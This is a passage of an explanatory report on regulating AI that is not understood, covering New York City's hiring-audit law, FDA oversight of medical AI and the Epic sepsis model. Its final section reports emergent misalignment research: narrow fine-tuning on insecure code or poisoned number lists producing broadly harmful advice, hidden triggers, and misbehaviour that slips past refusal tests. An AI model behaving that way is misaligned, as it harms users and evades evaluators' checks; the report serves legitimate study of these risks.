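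*Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, by a British engineer who writes as prof serious (2026), makes the fullest case for restraint. It argues that rules against speculative harms can block the experiments that would show whether the harms are real, so the uncertainty used to justify the rules persists. Such rules also protect established firms. Engineers build products around them, and undoing those design choices may be much harder than repealing the rules. If so, the harm from early action does not simply add up day by day, and the asymmetry on which Kolt and colleagues rely shrinks or disappears. LaForge and colleagues favour more governance, but they also warn that a panicked response to a new AI function could lock in its more dangerous features.

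The proposed alternative is an observatory that would collect data and reports of incidents and near misses, with a direct route to bodies that can quickly order changes or restrict a use. Evidence from tests and near misses would be enough for these bodies to act before anyone is harmed. An interim test result that reveals a dangerous ability is such evidence, so the engineer and a precautionary regulator could support the same intervention. They disagree about dangers that no test has yet shown, where the engineer would wait and the regulator might not.

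Carne Ross, a former British diplomat, goes much further in *How Power Works*. He argues that neither government regulation nor self-regulation by companies can work, because AI forms a complex system of countless agents that constantly adapt to one another. No authority can fully understand such a system or impose stability on it from above, and a central institution might even help harm spread. He applies this argument to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American standards body that would test the most capable models before release, at first voluntarily.

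This claim is too broad to hold for complex systems in general. Epidemics fit Ross's description, and governments have ended some of them. If each infected person would infect five others in an unprotected population, immunising more than 80% of people brings the average number of new infections per case below one, and the outbreak shrinks. Health officials can control an epidemic statistically, though incompletely, by lowering this average, without knowing who would have caught the disease or understanding every contact between people.

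Ross has better arguments that do not depend on complexity. Anyone can copy and alter an openly available model, rival states expect a military advantage from moving fastest, and companies expect the winner to take most of the market. These obstacles to enforcement would be just as serious if every AI system were easy to understand.

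## New York City's hiring law: requiring an audit

A law on AI can fail for reasons that have little to do with complexity, as New York City has found with hiring software. Many employers use programs that score, rank or filter job applicants. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and put into effect in July 2023, requires these employers to hire an outsider to count how different groups of applicants fare, and to publish the results. It does not prescribe how the programs must work or require an official to inspect them. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

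### Who has to comply

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists their duties. An independent auditor must examine the tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. DLA Piper also mentions a right to opt out by requesting another selection process, but Wright and colleagues note that the employer need not provide an alternative unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

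Under the department's rules, software counts as a tool covered by the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. A bank that gives a program's score 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions, an interview 35% and a written test 25% therefore needs an audit. It could keep using the same software on the same applicants without an audit if it swapped the weights of the score and the interview and never let the score overrule the other criteria.

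Each employer decides whether the law requires an audit of its hiring tool, and outsiders have no formal way under the law to challenge that decision. An applicant can therefore be screened by the same product at two companies and find an audit at only one.

### Working out the impact ratio

Each audit centers on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a program selects 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 24 of 80 in another, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the second group's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb federal agencies have long used, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Selecting two more people from the second group would raise its ratio to 0.81.

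This measure suits opaque software because an auditor needs only a list of applicants, their groups and the outcomes, not the model's weights. But the ratio doesn't show whether a gap could easily be due to chance, which depends on the number of applicants. If both groups in the example had the same chance of selection, a gap at least as large as the one observed would still occur by chance about one time in six. With ten times as many applicants and the same two selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.75, but such a gap would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 times.

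The ratio also does not show whether the rejected applicants could have done the job. A value of 0.75 might mean that the program penalises something irrelevant, or that the groups differed in relevant experience. The required audit does not cover age or disability. It also gives no figure for human recruiters, so an applicant who reads a poor result cannot tell whether a human would have been fairer.

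Some programs give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) object in *Local Law 144* that this can miss large differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1. But if 18 of the 20 highest scorers are in the first group, an employer that interviews only those 20 selects 18% of the first group and 2% of the second, a ratio of 0.11. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, a firm that carries out these audits.

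The law sets no passing mark. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers need not act on an audit's results under the department's guidance. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 could publish it and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, though the employer might lose a discrimination case under other laws. The city hoped that applicants would avoid biased employers and that employers would buy fairer software to avoid losing them.

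### A search of 391 employers

Applicants can do that only if they can find the audits. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for them as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked what the students had found, and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the researchers had missed anything.

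Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the employers came from a list of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. Because the students did not submit applications, they could not see notices sent only to applicants.

Wright and colleagues found no audit for about 95% of these employers, but they cannot tell how many of them broke the law. An employer with no audit on its site may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it has hidden or posted somewhere obscure. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot distinguish a breach from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered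 the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looks reassuring, but employers choose what to publish. Several auditors told Lara Groves and co-authors, in interviews for a companion study, that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A company's lawyers might well advise this, because a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case much more expensive than the fine. The maximum daily fine for a single continuing violation adds up to $547,500 over a year, and few expected the city to impose it.

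### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count because the reports that Wright and colleagues collected had about 30 ratios each, so low values could be rare overall and still appear in many reports.

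Missing data make the figures less certain than they look. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could shift a result. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n* known applicants, and *x* further applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between

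s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and failed, and the upper limit that they all belonged to it and succeeded. In the example above, 20 unknown applicants would put the second group's rate between 24% and 44%, and its impact ratio between 0.60 and 1.10. Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants were unknown, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants were spread across groups in the same way as the known ones.

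Some audits were only loosely connected to the employer that posted them. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they set different cut-off scores. When there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. One audit drew its applicants' scores from a random number generator, so its results reflected the generator rather than the hiring tool.

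### How the city enforced it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it checked, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of their auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt's employer, DCI Consulting, sells such audits and has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

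All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The department was therefore checking companies that had at least tried to comply, and it still missed most of what the state's auditors found. The comparison doesn't show how many other employers had ignored the law.

The department mostly waited for complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer. In its response, the department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because applicants seldom know that software has scored them and most calls to the helpline don't reach the department.

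The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix the complaints process and to consult the city's technology office, which its staff had rarely done. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential problems the auditors had identified. Its legal powers are also in dispute. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement. The department can read company websites without any special power, but it needs access to an employer's records to find out how the employer weighs a score.

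### What changed in 2026

The department now has more capacity. In March, Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani's Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch* (2026) reported a proposed budget cut of 8.5% and a six-month wait between a complaint and an investigation. By November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) described a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, a commissioner who came from federal consumer protection. The law firm advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacted them.

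A proposed city law, the POWER Act, would let individuals, workers and non-profit groups sue over unlawful business practices, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). If the council passes it and courts apply it to hiring software, enforcement will no longer depend on one department. None of this changes the definition that allows employers to exempt themselves. It is also unclear how much attention hiring will get from an agency that is pursuing subscription traps, hidden fees and chatbots too. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144.

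Changes in discrimination law have altered the risk of publishing a bad result. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent. But in December 2025 New York State wrote liability for such effects into its human rights law. An employer with a low ratio now faces less risk from federal agencies, but a private plaintiff could still use the figure in state court.

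Other states have not copied the audit requirement. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited the tool. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to disclose their tools. It does not require audits, but courts may take an employer's own bias testing into account.

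### Four causes of failure

The software's opacity explains the least about these problems. Even if all employers replaced their neural networks with printed tables of points, they could still claim an exemption, hide a poor result or pool their data with another company's, and the helpline would still misdirect callers. Opacity matters more after an audit finds a low ratio, when someone has to work out why it is low and whether next year's version of the program will also produce a low ratio.

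Letting employers decide whether the law covers them is a more serious flaw, because the rest of the law applies only to those that accept that it does. Wright and colleagues would define a tool by its purpose, so that any system that uses applicants' data to score or rank them would need an audit, however the employer uses the results. An inspector could then tell whether the law applies by checking what the employer has bought. However, some harmless software would also need an audit.

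Auditors also lack access to the model and its training data. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, who keep both, but the law places duties only on the employer. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules leave it to the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that vendors could let auditors run any test they like through a remote connection, without handing over the model's weights. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, explain that the European Union goes further for the largest online platforms, letting approved researchers obtain platform data through a regulator. They also warn that established audit firms may reduce ambitious methods to standard routines.

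Weak enforcement is the easiest cause to fix with money and training, and the city has begun to provide both. Better-trained officials would probably find most of the 17 problems the department missed, but they would still struggle with an employer that has posted nothing and says its interviews count for more than its software.

### Can an audit duty build a profession?

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it was a first attempt at requiring audits. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 organisations auditing under the law. Some have gone beyond its minimum requirements. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, adds checks on how a company governs its software and assesses risk. Wright and colleagues think the law's main benefit may be making employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them.

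The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some companies erased earlier figures by posting a new audit at the same web address. Much of the record survives because researchers saved copies. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend a public register, which would keep past audits available at little cost.

Comparing employers that publish audits with those that do not would prove little about whether audits make hiring fairer, because the two groups may differ in other ways. The city could require all large employers to register their scoring tools and report selection rates confidentially, then randomly choose which must begin audits now and which in two years. If audits work, disparities should shrink faster in the first group. Researchers could also send both groups matched fictitious applications that differ only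 in the applicant's apparent race or sex, to separate discrimination from differences in qualifications.

A second draw could test whether it matters who pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. Hiring audits might not respond in the same way, because a second inspector can check a smokestack reading, but there may be no right answer about which applicants to count. The trial would also need to track how well new employees perform, because an employer can achieve a perfect impact ratio by letting every applicant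 through.

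## Medical AI: approving a product by its results

An audit under New York's hiring law counts whom a program selects, but it doesn't check whether those people can do the job. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve a medicine when trials show that patients who take it do better than patients who don't, even if nobody knows why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has been in use for half a century, and researchers are still uncertain how it steadies patients' moods. Medicine is therefore the strongest counterexample to the claim that governments cannot regulate products they do not understand.

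A randomised trial makes this possible because patients are assigned to the drug or a placebo at random. Suppose 1,000 patients receive the drug and 1,000 receive the placebo. The two groups should then differ in age, diet or severity of illness only by luck. If 100 people die in the placebo group and 70 in the other, a gap at least that large would occur by luck alone less than 2% of the time. A regulator can conclude that the drug probably saves lives without knowing what it does inside a cell.

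### London's argument and its limits

The philosopher Alex John London applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. Critics of opaque diagnostic systems wanted the systems' conclusions to come with the kind of justification an engineer gives for the design of a bridge. London replied that engineers can give one because they know nearly all the relevant causes, whereas medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concluded that rejecting a more accurate system because nobody can explain it will lead to some patients' deaths.

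London discussed a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than its rivals but ranked patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London thought the network's forecast was right for patients who receive the usual care, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs intensive care, a task on which nobody had tested it. This is a fair reading, but an accuracy score would not have revealed the danger. Caruana's group noticed it only because a simpler model trained on the same data contained the pattern as an explicit rule.

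London wanted authorities to restrict each system to the tasks on which developers had demonstrated its accuracy, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats. Developers would test the system on data from varied settings and compare it with current care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Auditors would recheck its accuracy as clinical conditions changed.

Those later checks matter because medical AI is less like a drug after approval. A tablet made this year contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trial, but a software company can replace its model overnight. Treating one patient with a drug also rarely changes how it works in the next, although antibiotics are an exception because resistance spreads. But a diagnostic program can change what doctors do, and the records of what they did may become data for testing or retraining the program.

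### What the FDA asks for

With some exceptions, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, in which the maker shows that the device itself is safe and effective. Devices with the highest risk need premarket approval, for which the FDA usually expects clinical trials.

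One De Novo decision in 2018 came close to London's standard. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it at ten primary care sites and compared its results for 819 people with those of an independent reading centre. The program detected 87% of the people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. The researchers had set minimums of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

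Few AI devices have evidence of this quality. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing on people. A maker may instead test its model on stored scans for which doctors have already established the diagnosis. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* states its main finding in its title, and adds that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of devices, each cleared because it resembles the one before. An accurate reading of a scan helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment. The success of drug regulation therefore supports stricter regulation than most medical AI faces.

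### Approving a change before anyone makes it

The FDA partly addresses the problem of products that change by using predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a maker describes future modifications and the tests they must pass, and the agency reviews the plan along with the original device. If the maker keeps to the plan, it can release the modified version without a new application. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) traces the idea to a 2019 discussion paper and the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers all three routes to market.

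The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), an earlier version of the guidance, describes a hypothetical intensive care program that reads a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so we will assume that the original program detects 90% of unstable episodes and that the plan allows this rate to fall by up to 3 percentage points.

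Before approval, the maker writes a description of modifications, in this case promising fewer false alarms and a sensitivity (the share of real episodes detected) of at least 87%. A modification protocol explains how the maker will gather data, keep test data separate from training data, retrain the model, measure its performance and distribute the update. In an impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits of the change against its risks, such as a missed emergency.

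After approval, the maker retrains the model and runs the agreed tests. Suppose the new version detects 445 of 500 episodes, or 89%. The 95% confidence interval extends down to 86.3%, so the maker cannot rule out a larger loss than the plan allows, even though 89% itself looks good enough. If the new version detects 1,780 of 2,000 episodes, also 89%, the interval extends down only to 87.6%. The version passes, provided false alarms have fallen significantly. The maker updates the label, informs users and documents the change in its own quality records.

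In another scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. This could be more valuable than the planned improvement, but the plan has no method for testing such predictions, so the maker must apply to the FDA again before claiming that the model can make them. A planned change also needs a new application if the maker departs from the protocol in a way that could significantly affect safety, for example by judging the model's answers against a different reference standard.

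Such a plan lets the regulator control a changing product without reading its weights. But the plan can only cover changes that the maker foresees. Retraining may also alter behaviour that none of the agreed tests measures, as experiments with fine-tuned language models have shown. In non-binding guidance, the FDA therefore asks makers how they will track adverse events for each update, spot worse performance in particular groups of patients and, where possible, return to an earlier version.

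### The Epic sepsis model

None of these controls applies to a product that the agency never reviews. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a program to predict sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, a weighted sum of patient data that the program converts into a probability. Statisticians can easily interpret such a model if they have the weights, but Epic's was proprietary, so its opacity came from commercial secrecy and had little to do with the mathematics.

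*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients, with a sensitivity of 33% (the share of sepsis cases it flagged) and a positive predictive value of 12% (the share of flagged patients who had sepsis). Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model caught about 22 of these cases and missed the other 44, while raising 158 false alarms. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

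Fierce Healthcare reported that the researchers described their study as the first independent validation of the tool. They measured an area under the curve of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. This figure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, senior author Karandeep Singh explained that Epic had defined sepsis using billing codes, which his group considered too imprecise for clinical use. People need to agree on how to define the outcome before they can approve a product by its results.

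Epic had released the model without FDA clearance. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, but only if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and a proprietary score probably does not meet that condition. In 2022 guidance, the FDA classed software as a device if it raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the agency has since relaxed its oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can review for themselves. As with New York's hiring tools, whether a product has to be tested depends largely on a definition. Singh called for more regulatory oversight and for open models that hospitals could easily check, and turn off if the models proved useless, according to Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021).

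### A better model with the same difficulty

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version's area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

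The results varied widely between sites. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The counts below are calculated from their figures and exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model could not give them a reliable score.

| Health system | Threshold score | Sepsis cases per 1,000 encounters | Patients flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
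|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 41 | about 190 | 25 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 64 | about 150 | 38 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 35 | about 85 | 21 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 18 | about 55 | 11 |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The omitted patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better with infections patients arrive with than with those they develop in hospital, which would improve its results at hospitals where most sepsis begins in the emergency department. They recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. They did not measure whether the model reduced deaths.

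The choice of statistic also affects how good the model looks. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and researchers often judge it by each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.86 for 31,951 hospital stays judged this way. Judging every score separately reduced the area under the curve to 0.62 and the positive predictive value from 14.5% to 4%. The first method may suit a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch, but the second is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to respond to the latest alert.

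Alerts can also affect the measure used to judge them. The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient showed signs of organ damage. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small there. But the old version had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so their comparison cannot show how those alerts had affected doctors' orders.

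### What recalls reveal

For devices that do go through the FDA, recalls are a rough measure of how well the initial review works. Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recall events, most of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Of these events, 43% occurred within a year of clearance, about twice the rate earlier research had reported for 510(k) devices in general. Still, only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year.

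Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. For example, if makers recalled 4% of devices with reported validation, they would recall about 10% of comparable devices without it. The link may not be causal, because companies that skip clinical studies may also be careless in other ways. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

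A later analysis points in the same direction but is less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which makers recalled 43, and estimated that the recall rate was 39% higher when information on clinical studies was missing. The 95% interval ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high, so the data are also compatible with no link.

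Recalls are an incomplete measure, because they include only faults that somebody noticed. A device can look safe because nobody compares its answers with what later happens to patients. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the 2025 study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors pressure these companies to launch early, but the companies may also have more customers to notice faults.

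### Generative AI and the licensed doctor

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of them used generative AI, which produces new text or images. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, disputes this and cites UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025 that combines a language model for conversation with a fixed medical protocol. The disagreement may be about whether such a hybrid counts as generative AI.

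In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes it as a request for views, not a change of policy. Devices are usually tested on a representative sample, but the agency's central admission is that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

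The FDA is considering an approach based loosely on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests of medical knowledge, safe behaviour and consistency. Its maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance by running the device in a hospital without showing its answers to staff. Requirements would be stricter for devices that act more independently or whose wrong answers could do more harm. The FDA would assess the finished product, because a company may build it on another firm's foundation model and adapt it heavily.

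The comparison with doctors has weak points. An examination can test just a sample of a doctor's knowledge because examiners know from long experience what people who pass it can do. A language model may pass the same examination, possibly after seeing the questions in its training data, and then make a mistake that no doctor would make. A hospital also knows when it has hired a different doctor, whereas the supplier of a foundation model might change it without telling the device's maker. According to Covington, the FDA is asking whether contracts and technical controls could prevent this. The agency also proposes that suppliers voluntarily file confidential information about their models.

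The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain clearance, supports this exchange because a study before release covers only one version of a device at one time. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the agency has endorsed similar exchanges for other devices but has been reluctant to make them, and that it may need new legal powers to enforce monitoring. It is also unsettled who would do the monitoring. The medical ethicist Kellie Owens told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but don't always do so.

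Monitoring has to detect performance drift, which is a change in a model's accuracy. Drift can occur even when the model stays the same, because patients, equipment or medical practice have changed. Detecting it can take months. Suppose a hospital with 20,000 stays a year wants to know whether the share of sepsis cases its model catches has fallen from 60% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 190 confirmed cases. If 3.3% of stays involve sepsis, collecting that many cases requires nearly 5,800 stays, or about three and a half months of data. Staff must also find the cases that the model missed. Pooling data from many hospitals would be faster, but it could hide a failure at one of them.

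### When results are enough

The retinal program has a narrow task, answering one question about one kind of photograph, so a trial with 819 people can cover most of the cases it will be used on. No trial of that size could represent everything people might ask a medical chatbot. Specialists also graded the photographs without seeing the program's results, which gave the trial a measurable outcome that did not depend on the program. Sepsis is harder to measure because its definition depends partly on decisions that an alert can influence.

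The other two conditions are a stable population and monitoring after release, and each can partly make up for weakness in the other. A hospital whose patients and methods rarely change can rely on an old trial for longer than one that has just opened a cancer ward, which needs new results soon even if the software has not changed. Regulators could write these differences into the approval, for example by allowing a sepsis model to send alerts only after a silent trial on the hospital's own patients, with a threshold chosen from that trial. Lee and colleagues also suggest that clearance should expire unless the maker supplies confirming data.

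## Narrow training with broad effects: the emergent misalignment experiments

Experiments on language models give reason to doubt an assumption behind the FDA's predetermined change control plans, that a maker can tell in advance which behaviour retraining might alter. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot to write insecure computer code and found that it then gave harmful advice about marriage, money and boredom. They had first reported the effect in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers did not intend and that conflict with ordinary human values. They used "emergent" in Jason Wei's sense, since the behaviour appears mainly in larger models.

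### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. In one example, the program copies a file and lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but after this training it did so more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

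They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. The researchers discarded incoherent answers and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. It told one user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman, and told a bored user to try expired medicines. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1 but was close to zero with the small GPT-4o-mini. A developer who tested a dataset only on a small model could therefore be falsely reassured about a large one.

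Control experiments narrow down the cause. Betley and colleagues trained models on secure answers to the same requests and saw no such misalignment, so fine-tuning on code does not cause it by itself. In another control, they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it openly, for instance to teach a security class. These models learned to produce the same code but did not become broadly misaligned either. The researchers suggest that the model learns the intent that the examples imply. A programmer who hides a vulnerability in a stranger's software probably means harm, unlike a teacher who demonstrates one.

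The remaining control was a model fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. It complied with them but did not volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model did volunteer such answers but usually still refused plainly harmful requests, so an evaluator who tested only for refusals could have passed it.

Other versions were even harder to catch. One model misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. To train another, the researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 of these lists. The lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but no harmful text for a reviewer to remove. The fine-tuned model gave the most misaligned answers when the questions had the same format as the training lists.

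### A character the model already had

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning causes the effect by eroding a model's earlier safety training. This cannot fully explain it, because Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a base model, which had no such training, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced it in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests.

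Wang's group at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise. The researchers compared the average strength of each feature before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that looked most relevant. They then tried "steering", which means adding a feature to the activations and observing how the model's answers change.

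Ten features had a strong influence on misalignment. The strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. In their account, when fine-tuning rewards bad advice about cars, strengthening an unpleasant character is an easy way to make that advice more likely and so reduce the loss. Because the same character has views on crime, power and other people, strengthening it also affects the model's answers on those subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account by extracting the relevant pattern from a model that has not yet been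 misaligned and comparing the pattern's influence with that of random patterns.

### Quick repairs

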